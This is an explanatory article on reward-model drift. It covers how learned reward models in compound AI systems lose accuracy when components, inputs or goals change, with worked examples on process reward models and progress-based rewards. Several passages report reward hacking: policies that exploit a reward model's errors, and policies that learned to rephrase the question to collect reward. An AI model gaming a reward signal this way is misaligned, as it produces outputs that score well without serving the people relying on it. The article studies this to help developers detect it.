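# Reward-model drift: keeping learned reward models accurate when parts of an AI system change

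## Reward models in systems made of several parts

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how good an AI system's output is. Developers train it on examples of better and worse outputs, then use it to score new outputs when judging each one directly would be impractical. Reward-model drift is the loss of accuracy that can follow when someone replaces, retrains or re-prompts another part of the system without updating the reward model. Drift can occur with a single language model, but a system built from many models and tools has more parts whose changes can cause it. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in such systems and proposes a method for keeping their reward models up to date.

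### Components and configurations

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined a compound AI system as one that tackles its task with multiple interacting components, such as repeated calls to a language model, search tools or other external programs. Such systems were already common. Zaharia and colleagues cited a finding from the software company Databricks that 60% of large language model applications used some form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents the system has just looked up.

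Take a small system of this kind, one that answers factual questions. It has three components, each of which takes an input and passes on an output. A query rewriter, itself a language model, turns the user's question into a search query. A retriever takes the query and returns the k passages that match it best. An answering model reads the question together with the passages and writes the answer. A run scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and this score for the output of the whole system is the global reward. (Wu and colleagues built a larger version for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Theirs has two further language-model components and gives partial credit for partly matching answers.)

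A component's configuration is everything in it that a developer can adjust: its prompt, weights, choice of model and numerical settings. The retriever's configuration is its search method and k, while the answering model's is mostly the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) uses "system configuration" for the complete assignment of models and parameter values, so changing any one of them produces a new configuration. Data flows from upstream components to downstream ones, so the rewriter is upstream of the retriever and the answering model, and the answering model is downstream of the other two.

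How well one component's output serves the system depends on the other components. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a model that writes search queries, which should ideally suit the particular retriever that receives them. Gravara and colleagues measured a similar dependence in a question-answering system that retrieves k passages and then sends each question to either a small local model or a larger commercial one. With one pair of models, answer quality rose by 3.2 points as k went from 0 to 3, levelled off between 5 and 10, and fell beyond that as more irrelevant passages were included. The best k was 5 when most questions went to the commercial model and 15 when only the hardest did. Effects of this kind can be small. When Wu and colleagues varied k from 1 to 25 in their HotpotQA system, the global reward stayed between 0.33 and 0.36.

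### Why train a reward model at all

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate prompts for the rewriter and 250 test questions. Trying every prompt on every question takes 5,000 runs of the whole system. In practice it takes more, because language models give different outputs on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a prompt works. Testing the components one at a time would take fewer runs, but Gravara and colleagues argue that it gives wrong answers because the settings interact. The developer also cannot tune the whole system by gradient descent, as one tunes a neural network, because gradients cannot pass back through a search engine in the middle of the chain.

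A reward model for search queries can score the rewriter's query without running the retriever or the answering model. Wu and colleagues compared their method, which works this way, with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for which they obtained a training signal by running the rest of the system. On a product-recommendation task, REINFORCE needed more than three times as much data and ended with lower accuracy, 21.9% against 24.2%. The uncertainties on those two figures overlap, so the evidence for the saving in data is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The reward models' initial training data for this three-component system required 120 full runs.

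The case is stronger still when quality is measured by human judgement. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small contract for human comparison data costs about $500,000, delivery takes about six weeks, and much of the data in the early batches has to be thrown away. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every output the model produces during training, which is more than human annotators could provide. So developers buy the comparisons once, fit a reward model to them, and optimise against the reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) calls a surrogate objective.

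### Two kinds of reward model

The better-known kind of reward model takes a prompt and a complete response, and returns a number that should be higher for responses people like more. Developers usually use these scores to train the model that produced the responses, called the policy, by adjusting it so that its responses score higher, which is how chatbots acquired much of their manner.

A local reward function (LRF) scores one component's output by the global reward it leads to. The rewriter's LRF takes the user's question and a candidate query and returns a score. This score should depend on whether the query leads to the right answer rather than on which query people prefer, because the user never reads the query.

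Both kinds learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input and a label recording which is better. For finished responses, the label comes from human annotators or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds, from a carefully prompted language model. For an LRF, it comes from running the system. Wu and colleagues run everything up to the LRF's component, sample two candidate outputs from that component, and then run the remaining components several times from each candidate. Each of these runs to the final output is called a rollout. The candidate whose rollouts have the higher average global reward is labeled as better.

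Suppose the question is where the director of *Jaws* was born, and the retriever matches keywords. One candidate query is "Jaws 1975 director birthplace", and the other is "Where was the person who directed the film Jaws born?" The developer runs ten rollouts from each. The terse query leads to a correct answer in eight of them and the full sentence in three, perhaps because its filler words retrieve irrelevant passages. (The counts are invented, here and below.) The developer therefore labels the terse query as the better one and adds the pair to the training set.

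### The pairwise loss and ranking accuracy

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to output y on input x, with y⁺ for the better output of a pair and y⁻ for the worse. The loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula comes from the 1952 Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that the first of two items wins is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If, like Lambert, we write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and then divide the numerator and denominator by the first item's strength, this probability becomes σ(r₁ − r₂). Training picks the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of the labels' probabilities. Because the model is probabilistic, it allows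 for some wrong labels, whether from a careless annotator or an unlucky batch of rollouts.

Suppose the rewriter's LRF gives the terse query 1.2 and the full sentence 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss, with natural logarithms, is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −0.8, σ would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training increases the difference in proportion to 1 − σ, so it pushes the wrongly ordered pair more than twice as strongly as the correctly ordered one.

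Adding 5 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Training on pairs determines only the differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Lambert notes that a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is still a Bradley–Terry model, and the LRFs of Wu and colleagues use the same formula that a model of human taste would.

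Reward models are usually judged by ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the better output higher. Guessing yields 50%. On held-out pairs from five compound systems, Wu and colleagues report an average of 78% for their LRFs, with 72% on HotpotQA and a range from 65% on medical questions to 91% on code generation. They also gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, 20 worked examples and asked it to score the same outputs, and it averaged 49.5%. That fits the idea that one cannot tell whether an intermediate output is useful by looking at it, although they tried only this one judge, now an old model, and a stronger one might do better.

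Ranking accuracy is a coarse measure because it gives a pair of nearly equal outputs the same weight as a pair in which one output is much worse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that it may not reflect how useful a reward model is for picking the best of many candidates or for reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers fit the model to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, which can lead to worse policies than they would expect from looking at the comparisons directly. An accuracy figure also describes performance on a specific set of pairs, which came from a particular system at a particular time.

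### The problem

When a component changes, developers use an LRF's scores under a different configuration from the one that produced its training pairs. Suppose the developer of the question-answering system replaces the keyword retriever with one that matches by meaning and works best on full sentences. Ten new rollouts from each query now give six correct answers for the terse query and nine for the full sentence. The LRF still scores the terse query higher, at 1.2 against 0.4, so tuning the rewriter by those scores will make the system worse. More data from the old configuration would not have helped. Wu and colleagues prove that, if errors in the labels follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the function that minimises the loss is a positive multiple of the expected global reward. That expectation depends on the downstream components as they were when the rollouts ran, so even a perfectly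 trained LRF fits only the old system. The answering model's LRF also now receives passages unlike those in its training data, which is a separate problem that arises even where the correct scores have not changed. Some of these changes happen without any action by the developer. Gravara and colleagues point out that companies that rent out models withdraw old versions and that users start to ask different questions.

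Two other problems produce similar symptoms. The first is that people change what they want. If the operator decides that every answer must cite its source, the global reward has changed, and every reward model fitted to the old one is out of date even though no component has changed. Annotators' preferences may also change. Lambert lists as an open question whether repeatedly labelling the same kind of data alters a person's preferences.

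The other problem is over-optimisation, where a policy exploits errors that the reward model contained from the start. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer produced gains on the second. The policy had found outputs that the first model overrated, even though people's wishes and the other components had not changed.

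Over-optimisation and drift overlap in practice, because optimising a policy changes its outputs and therefore the system's configuration. The reward model may always have been wrong about the new outputs, but its errors had no effect until the policy began to produce such outputs. Whether to call the result exploitation or drift is then partly a matter of preference. Cases without any optimisation are clearly drift. For example, replacing the retriever without tuning anything can immediately lower the ranking accuracy of the rewriter's LRF on fresh pairs.

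Drift caused by a new retriever and a change in what people want have the same formal effect on the rewriter's LRF, since either can alter the correct score of an unchanged query for an unchanged question. If only the retriever has changed, the old global reward still holds, so the developer can get correct labels from fresh rollouts without consulting anybody. But if people's standard of quality has changed, rollouts scored by the old standard would only teach the LRF the same mistake again.

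## Which reward models a change makes inaccurate, and why

The new retriever in the question-answering system caused trouble for two LRFs, the rewriter's and the answering model's, for different reasons. To predict such effects for other changes, one needs an exact statement of the score an LRF ought to give. For a component that receives input x and produces output y, the correct local reward is

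q(x, y) = E[ R | x, y ; configurations of the downstream components ],

where R is the global reward and E is the average over everything random in the rest of the run. Rollouts estimate this average. Wu and colleagues count as downstream every component that receives information from the scored one, directly or through other components. While they compare two candidate outputs, they hold the outputs of all the other components fixed.

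An LRF is a learned approximation of q. Its ranking accuracy depends on the LRF itself, on q, and on the mix of inputs and outputs it scores. If nobody retrains the LRF, its accuracy can fall only if q or the mix changes. A change in q is target shift, which statisticians also call concept shift, and it means that the correct score for the same input and output has changed. A change in the mix while q stays the same is input shift, or covariate shift.

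In a chain of components, the location of a change determines which shift it causes. A new retriever causes target shift in the rewriter's LRF because the retriever is downstream of the rewriter, so q for the rewriter's queries depends on the retriever's configuration. The questions and queries that this LRF scores stay the same. In the answering model's LRF, a new retriever causes input shift because it changes the passages that arrive with each question. It cannot change q for a given answer, since nothing comes after the answering model and q is just the answer's score. Wu and colleagues name these two mechanisms.

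The retriever also has an LRF. Its q depends only on the answering model, so q doesn't change, but the LRF must now score sets of passages that the old retriever would never have returned. This is also input shift, because the retriever's outputs are part of the LRF's input.

This analysis assumes that each component runs once, as in the formal model of Wu and colleagues, which allows no loops. If a system calls the rewriter again whenever a search fails, the second call is downstream of the first. Changing the rewriter's prompt then changes the value of its first query, so its LRF undergoes both target shift and input shift.

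### When the correct score changes

Suppose the answering model is right 90% of the time when it receives the correct passage and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If a query finds the correct passage with probability p, the final answer is right with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which equals 0.1 + 0.8p.

The rewriter can write a narrow query, which includes every detail of the question, or a broad one, which has only the main terms. The narrow query ranks the correct passage first when the details match its wording, but may miss it altogether when they don't. The broad query usually finds the passage, though often ranks it below several others. So the narrow query does better when the retriever returns a single passage (k = 1), and the broad one when it returns 25.

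| Passages returned | Broad query finds the passage | Narrow query finds the passage | Final accuracy, broad | Final accuracy, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 30% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| k = 25 | 80% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.58 |

An LRF trained at k = 1 correctly scores the narrow query higher, since the broad query is worse by 0.16 at that setting. After the developer raises k to 25, the broad query is better by 0.16, but the LRF still scores the narrow one higher. Final accuracy nevertheless rises from 0.50 to 0.58, because the larger k helps narrow queries too. A developer who watches only final accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the rewriter's LRF now ranks the two queries wrongly and that accuracy would be another 0.16 higher with the broad query.

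Some target shifts leave the order of preference unchanged. Suppose the developer keeps k at 1 but installs an answering model that is right 95% of the time with the correct passage and 40% without it. Final accuracy becomes 0.40 + 0.55p, which is about 0.57 for the broad query and 0.68 for the narrow one. Both correct scores change, but their order stays the same, as it would with any answering model that does better with the passage than without it. The change in k was harmful because it raised p by 50 points for one query and by 10 for the other. If a method uses only the order of the scores, the new answering model does no harm to the rewriter's LRF in this example. The size of the gap can also matter, as when Wu and colleagues tune numerical settings and model choices by picking each option with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its local reward.

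The loss of ranking accuracy depends on the share of pairs that change order, s. Suppose the LRF's old accuracy, a, was the same on these pairs as on the rest. On the reversed pairs, its right rankings become wrong and its wrong ones right, so its new accuracy is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s. With a at 0.72, as on HotpotQA, and s at 0.2, accuracy falls to about 0.63. A more accurate LRF loses more, and a perfect one would fall from 1 to 0.8. The real loss is probably smaller than the loss calculated here, because the pairs that change order are likely to include many near ties, on which the LRF was already less accurate.

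In the question-answering system of Gravara and colleagues, the best number of passages to retrieve (k) depended on which model answered most of the questions. A classifier sends a question to the small local model if it is confident enough that the question is easy, so lowering the required confidence sends that model more questions. Gravara and colleagues trained no reward models, but an LRF for the retriever that had learned to score 5 passages above 15 when the required confidence was 0.9 would be wrong after a change to 0.3. At 0.3, retrieval added only 1.9 points to answer quality in total, so returning 5 passages would have lowered quality by less than that unless it was worse than returning none. A wrong choice could have lowered quality by more at 0.6, where retrieval added 6.3 points.

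### When the inputs change

Now suppose that a filter in front of the answering model sends requests for explanations to another system. Of the questions that reach the answering model, 80% ask for a name or a date and need a short answer. The other 20% are explanation requests that the filter missed, and they need a long answer. Suppose also that every preference pair contains one short answer and one long one, and that the answering model's LRF is so crude that it can learn only one preference about length. It learns to score the short answer higher, since that fits most of the pairs, so its ranking accuracy is 80%.

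The developer then loosens the filter, and short answers are right for only 40% of the inputs. The LRF's accuracy falls to 40%, which is worse than guessing. Every old preference pair is still correctly labelled because, for example, a question that asks for a date still calls for a short answer.

If the developer retrains this LRF on the new mix, it will learn to score the long answer higher and reach 60%, recovering 20 of the 40 lost points. To recover the rest, the developer would need an LRF that can tell the two sorts of question apart. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) reports a related result for machine-learning models in general, which it demonstrates in a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images. Improving an upstream model can make downstream models worse even after engineers retrain all of them.

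Real LRFs do learn preferences about length, though they can also learn much more. Wu and colleagues found that an LRF from their HotpotQA system gave higher scores to shorter outputs. They attribute this to the global reward, which compares the words of the answer with those of a reference answer, so superfluous words lower the score. The prompt they optimised against this LRF included an instruction to keep the component's output short. The preference helped this system, but a preference like this could make an LRF's scores misleading on a different mix of questions.

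Input shift would not make an LRF less accurate if it ranked every possible pair correctly, because its error would be zero on every input, however often each occurred. The LRFs of Wu and colleagues have an average ranking accuracy of 78%. In their product-recommendation system, the initial training used 60 preference pairs per component. Most inputs a component might receive do not closely resemble any of those pairs, so the LRF scores them using whatever patterns happened to fit its training pairs.

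### Changed prompts and changed policy

The damage that input shift can do depends on how far the new inputs and outputs are from the old ones. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derive a limit on this damage for a single language model trained against a reward model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They describe the reward model's training data with two distributions, one of the prompts that the developers chose for labelling and one of the responses that a reference policy (one model or a mixture of several) gave to them. In use, the reward model scores the current policy's responses to a new distribution of prompts.

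For each pair of prompt and response, let w be its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the training data. The limit is

|average error in use| ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training distribution),

where C is the square root of the average of w² over the training distribution. C equals 1 when nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. If the error on the training distribution is zero, so is the right-hand side, which is the argument about the perfect LRF in mathematical form.

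The inequality holds for any measure of error with a finite mean square, so we can check it on the filter example. Questions that need a short answer went from 80% of the inputs to 40%, so w is 0.5 for them. The rest went from 20% to 60%, so w is 3 for those. C is then √(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9), or about 1.41. If each misranked pair counts as an error of 1, the mean squared error in training was 0.2, and the inequality limits the new error rate to 1.41 × √0.2, or about 0.63. The actual rate was 0.60, so the limit is nearly exact here, though in other cases it may be far too high.

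The theorem also requires that anything that appears in use could have appeared in the training data. If the original filter had stopped every request for an explanation, w would be infinite for those requests and the theorem would guarantee nothing. An LRF that made no errors on the training distribution could still be wrong about every such request.

Tang and colleagues then split C into two factors, and C is at most their product. The first measures how much the new prompts differ from the old ones. The second measures how much the old and new policies' responses to the same prompt differ, using the prompt where they differ most. Suppose the mix of questions changes as it did with the filter, and the policy goes from writing long answers 10% of the time to writing them 90% of the time, whatever the question. The prompt factor is 1.41, as before, and the policy factor is about 2.85. If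 the reward model's root-mean-square error in training was 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error is at most 0.14 after the change of prompts alone, 0.28 after the change of policy alone, and 0.40 after both.

Tang and colleagues separate the factors because they have different causes and need different remedies. For example, prompts change when new users arrive, and the policy changes when developers train it further. The same division applies to compound systems if "prompt" means a component's input and "policy" means the component itself. When a developer replaces the retriever, the prompts change for the answering model's LRF, because that model's inputs now contain different passages. For the retriever's own LRF, it is the policy that has changed. The old labels remain true in both cases, and a developer may be able to keep using them by counting some more heavily than others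 (importance weighting).

The analysis holds the correct reward fixed, despite the words "reward shift" in the title, so C measures only input shift. When k goes from 1 to 25 in the example of broad and narrow queries, users ask the same questions and the rewriter writes the same queries, so C for the rewriter's LRF is exactly 1, even though the LRF's preference has become wrong. A developer who compared the LRF's current inputs and outputs with its training data would find no difference.

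### Components the reward model cannot see

So far, a change has caused target shift upstream and input shift downstream. That rule is reliable for a chain, but many compound systems have branches. STaRK-Prime, one of the five systems that Wu and colleagues built, searches a biomedical knowledge base for the items that answer a question. A Text Scorer rates items by their text, and a Relation Scorer rates them by their recorded relations to other items. An Aggregator then ranks the items by combining the two sets of scores, with an adjustable weight on each. Neither scorer uses the other's output, so neither is upstream of the other. Wu and colleagues state their two mechanisms by numbering the components in order and treating every lower-numbered one as upstream, which fits a chain but not these two scorers.

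A change to the Relation Scorer can still make the Text Scorer's LRF wrong. Suppose that, of three items A, B and C, only A is correct, and that the Aggregator adds the two scorers' scores with equal weight. The global reward is 1 if A comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. The Text Scorer has two candidate outputs for this question. Output P gives A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, overrating B. Output Q gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, overrating C. The old Relation Scorer gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

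| | Totals for A, B, C with output P | Reward | Totals for A, B, C with output Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Relation Scorer | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | 1.0, 0.2, 1.2 | 1/2 |
| New Relation Scorer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.2 | 1/2 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 |

The old Relation Scorer's low score for B offset the Text Scorer's mistake about B, while the new Relation Scorer offsets a mistake about C instead. The correct preference between P and Q has reversed, although the question, the two outputs and the Aggregator have not changed.

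Whether this counts as target shift depends on what the LRF receives. If it sees only the question and the text scores, the correct score for the same input and output has changed. If it also received the relation scores, the same question with the same two sets of scores would lead to the same ranking as ever. The LRF would merely be meeting new combinations of scores, which is input shift. In symbols, let u stand for everything that affects the result but that the LRF cannot see and the scored component does not influence. Then

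q(x, y) = Σ P(u | x) × E[ R | x, y, u ],

with the sum running over the possible values of u. A change can alter q through the second factor, by changing how downstream components respond, or through the first, by changing how often each u accompanies a given x. The upstream-and-downstream rule accounts only for the second factor.

The first factor can cause target shift even in LRFs downstream of the change, if information bypasses the scored component. Suppose a developer adds a hint writer to the question-answering system. It reads only the question and the top passage, while the answering model reads the hint and all the passages. For the question about the director of *Jaws*, a hint that names Steven Spielberg is useful if another passage is his biography and nearly useless if none is. If a new retriever returned the same top passage with different ones below it, the hint writer's input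 and hint would stay the same, but the hint's correct score would change.

Something similar happens when a component's input is a number whose meaning depends on the component that produced it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learns to compensate for a badly calibrated signal from elsewhere. When someone corrects the signal without telling the model's owners, the compensation makes the model's output wrong. An LRF for the STaRK-Prime Aggregator would be vulnerable to this if it saw only the two sets of scores and not the question. If the Text Scorer were given a new prompt, a text score of 0.8 might become much better evidence that an item is correct, and the best weights for the same scores would then be different.

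### From a change to the reward models it affects

Sculley and colleagues summed up their experience with machine-learning systems at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) draws a similar lesson from an image-captioning system, noting that better outputs from its components do not guarantee a better system. The maxim is a sound warning, but it doesn't help a developer decide which reward models to worry about or whether old training data are still usable. Old preference pairs are still labeled correctly under input shift and are at worst unrepresentative. Under target shift, some of the labels are now false, and training on them again would teach the LRF preferences that were correct for the old system.

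A change usually causes target shift if it can alter the final result while everything given to the LRF, including the output it scores, stays the same. It usually causes input shift if it alters how often the LRF receives particular inputs or outputs. A change can cause both, and one change often leads to another. For example, a developer who raises k may then retune the rewriter to write broader queries. The rewriter's LRF, which was already inaccurate about the value of queries, then also has to score queries of an unfamiliar kind. Wu and colleagues note that such shifts accumulate as optimisation proceeds, but they do not measure how much of the lost accuracy comes from each, so the table shows only where to expect a shift and gives no estimate of its size.

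| Change | Reward models affected | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| New configuration for one component | LRFs of components upstream of it | Target shift |
| | The component's own LRF | Input shift (changed policy); also target shift if the component runs more than once per run |
| | LRFs of components downstream of it | Input shift (changed prompts); also target shift if the change affects the result in a way the LRF cannot see |
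| | LRFs of components on a parallel branch | Target shift if the LRF cannot see the changed component's output; input shift if it can |
| Users ask different questions | All LRFs | Input shift (changed prompts); also target shift for LRFs that do not see the question |
| Further training of a policy against its reward model | That reward model | Input shift (changed policy) |
| New definition of the global reward | All LRFs | Target shift |

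## Choosing what a reward model predicts so that fewer changes affect it

The rewriter's LRF predicts the result that a query leads to, so it became wrong when the developer replaced the retriever. The developer could instead have trained a reward model to predict whether a query is good in itself, for example whether it mentions everything the question asks about, which doesn't depend on the retriever. This prediction is less useful, because a query can mention everything and still find nothing. The developer has to choose between the two predictions before training, since they need different labels.

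Researchers have studied the choice of what to predict most closely in mathematical reasoning, where a language model solves a problem in written steps. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes PRMs that predict whether a step is correct from PRMs that predict how likely the solution is to end in the right answer.

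### Correct steps and promising steps

The usual training data for correctness are PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on steps from 12,000 problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with a language model called the completer. They had it finish each partial solution eight times and checked the final answers. The "soft" label for the last step in the partial solution is the share of answers that were right. The "hard" label, which they used to train their PRM, is 1 if at least one answer was right and 0 otherwise.

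The soft label estimates the same kind of quantity as an LRF, with the completer as the downstream component. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a PRM trained on such labels estimates the completer's potential, which can differ considerably from the correctness of the step.

Suppose a counting problem has two correct first steps, one starting a short algebraic argument and the other a long list of cases. In this invented example, a weak completer finishes the argument correctly 20% of the time and the list 50% of the time. A stronger one manages 90% and 70%, because it can do the algebra but still makes mistakes in a long list. Replacing the weak completer with the strong one reverses the order of the soft labels, which is target shift. The correctness labels are 1 for both steps whichever model finishes the solution. Hard labels are a compromise. With eight attempts, the weak completer succeeds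 at least once in 83% of cases after the algebraic step and almost always after the other, so both steps usually get the same label, 1.

A developer who has a reward model predict correctness loses the distinction between steps that advance a solution and steps that are correct but make no progress, such as restating the question. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A step's correctness is therefore weak evidence that the solution will succeed.

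Developers can also train a reward model on both labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a model with two outputs. The first predicts whether the current step is correct, using another language model's judgments as labels. The second predicts the chance of final success, using labels estimated from rollouts. If the developer changed the completer, only the labels for the second output would go out of date.

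### Using a reward model with another policy

Predicting correctness prevents target shift when the completer changes, but a new policy also produces different steps, which the PRM may score inaccurately. Wang, Li and colleagues found an early sign of this problem when they used their PRM to choose among 256 solutions from a policy built on Mistral-7B and compared its choices with majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the PRM's choices were right 37.3% of the time and voting 35.1%. After they trained the policy against the PRM, accuracy was 41.1% for the PRM's choices and 42.3% for voting. On easier problems, the PRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0.

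Target shift cannot explain this result, because the completer used to produce the labels was a separate model that never changed. An outcome reward model, which scores finished solutions and so needs no completer, also went from 1.3 points ahead of voting on MATH500 to 1.0 behind. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger policy. The policy may also have learned to exploit the PRM's errors, and voting is harder to beat when the policy is right more often.

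More recent attempts to use a PRM with a new policy have gone better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and labelled each step as correct or incorrect by a majority vote over 16 judgements from a 32-billion-parameter model. They used the resulting PRM to train a different policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking final answers against known answers. A version of the PRM that gave verdicts without written reasoning reached only 44.1%, so most of the lead over answer-checking depended on that reasoning. In both PRM runs, the reward was the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judgements of correctness can carry over to another policy, but weaker evidence about step-by-step credit.

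Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM on the solutions in PRM800K, using a language model's probabilities for each possible position of the first mistake instead of the human labels. When this PRM chose among 256 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it beat majority voting by up to 6.9 points. Using it as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave an accuracy 4 points higher than using a reward based on the final answer. A PRM trained on the same solutions with the human labels did worse as a training reward, because policies quickly learned to exploit it. Both PRMs predicted correctness, so predicting correctness was not enough to make a reward model safe to optimise against.

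These results compare a transferred PRM with other rewards, so they don't measure how much accuracy it lost in the transfer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, for a model that predicts whether an AI agent's run will succeed. The model's score is the probability that it ranks a successful run above a failed one. On runs by a policy absent from the training data, the average score was 0.795 when the data came from one other policy and 0.835 when they came from two. On policies that were in the training data, it was about 0.86. The tasks were the same throughout, so the gain came from the variety of policies. The same approach did not work for new kinds of task, on which the trained model was no better than an untrained one. A developer who expects to replace the policy has a reason to collect training data from several policies at the start, even if only one of them is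 in use.

Reward models for whole responses can also be reused with different policies. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports that tuning a reward model on data from Llama-3-8B-Instruct made it better for training Mistral-7B, by up to 4.8 points on a benchmark of chat responses.

If the reward model predicts a chance of success, a developer may be able to recalibrate it for a new policy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes how to do this by starting several runs from each partial solution, counting how many succeed, and fine-tuning the PRM to predict a range for the success rate. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) note that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success. Their correction substantially improved calibration on two sets of mathematical problems, for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably.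 In the counting example, though, the new completer reversed the order of the two steps, and an adjustment that only raises or lowers all the scores can't correct the ranking.

### Measuring progress with a separate model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also label steps with a completer, but they choose it deliberately and keep it separate from the policy they want to improve. They call it the prover. The reward for a step is the progress it brings, meaning the change in the prover's chance of success:

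A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the problem with the steps so far, a is the new step, and V(s) and Q(s, a) are the prover's chances of success before and after that step. Reinforcement-learning researchers call A the advantage. If a step raises the prover's chance from 0.3 to 0.5, it earns 0.2. Restating the question leaves the chance at 0.3 and earns nothing, whereas a reward equal to Q would give 0.3 for each restatement. Setlur and colleagues found that training on Q from strong provers produced policies that only rephrased the question.

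Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, because the standard training algorithm already computes the policy's own advantages from final results. A much weaker prover fails whatever the step, and a much stronger one succeeds whatever the step, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues often built the prover by letting the policy try K times and keeping the best solution. If the policy succeeds with probability p from some point, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Take two steps after which the policy succeeds 10% and 30% of the time:

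| Attempts (K) | Prover's success after the worse step | Prover's success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter policy, K = 4 did better than K = 2 or K = 32. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than the policy itself.

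A fixed prover also removes one source of drift. The correct reward for a step depends on the prover, not the policy, so further training of the policy causes input shift but no target shift. When Setlur and colleagues used progress as a training reward, their policies outperformed the provers within a few updates, but the unchanged reward model continued to help. Final accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with a reward for the final result alone. They could not test updating the prover during training, but they expected it to increase the benefit.

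It may seem odd that progress as measured by an inferior model can still lead a policy to right answers. Part of the explanation is that progress adds up over a solution. Each step begins with the chance of success at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel:

total progress = final result − V(problem).

The last term depends on the prover but is the same for every solution to a given problem, so correct solutions have the highest total progress whichever prover the developer chooses. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) similarly proves that using any policy's advantage function as a process reward preserves the original task's optimal policy, while using Q sometimes does not. The training rule of Setlur and colleagues credits a step only with its own progress, not that of later steps, so their analysis adds the condition that the prover and the policy should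 not disagree too strongly about which steps help. The developer gives up credit that fits the current policy, because steps are rewarded for helping the prover.

The cancellation works because the next state in a written solution is always the old text plus the step the model just wrote. In the question-answering system, however, the state after a query also depends on the retriever, which someone may replace.

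### Rewards on actions and rewards on states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens to a learned reward when the same action begins to lead somewhere else. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from an expert's behaviour. The difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Given a reward r for moving from state s to state s′, one can pick any function Φ of the state and use

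r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead, where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. The best policy stays the same. The added part is a shaping term, and it is harmless while s′ stands for the state the agent really reaches. But a reward function that receives only s and the action has to build in some assumption about s′, and what it learns is where the action led during training.

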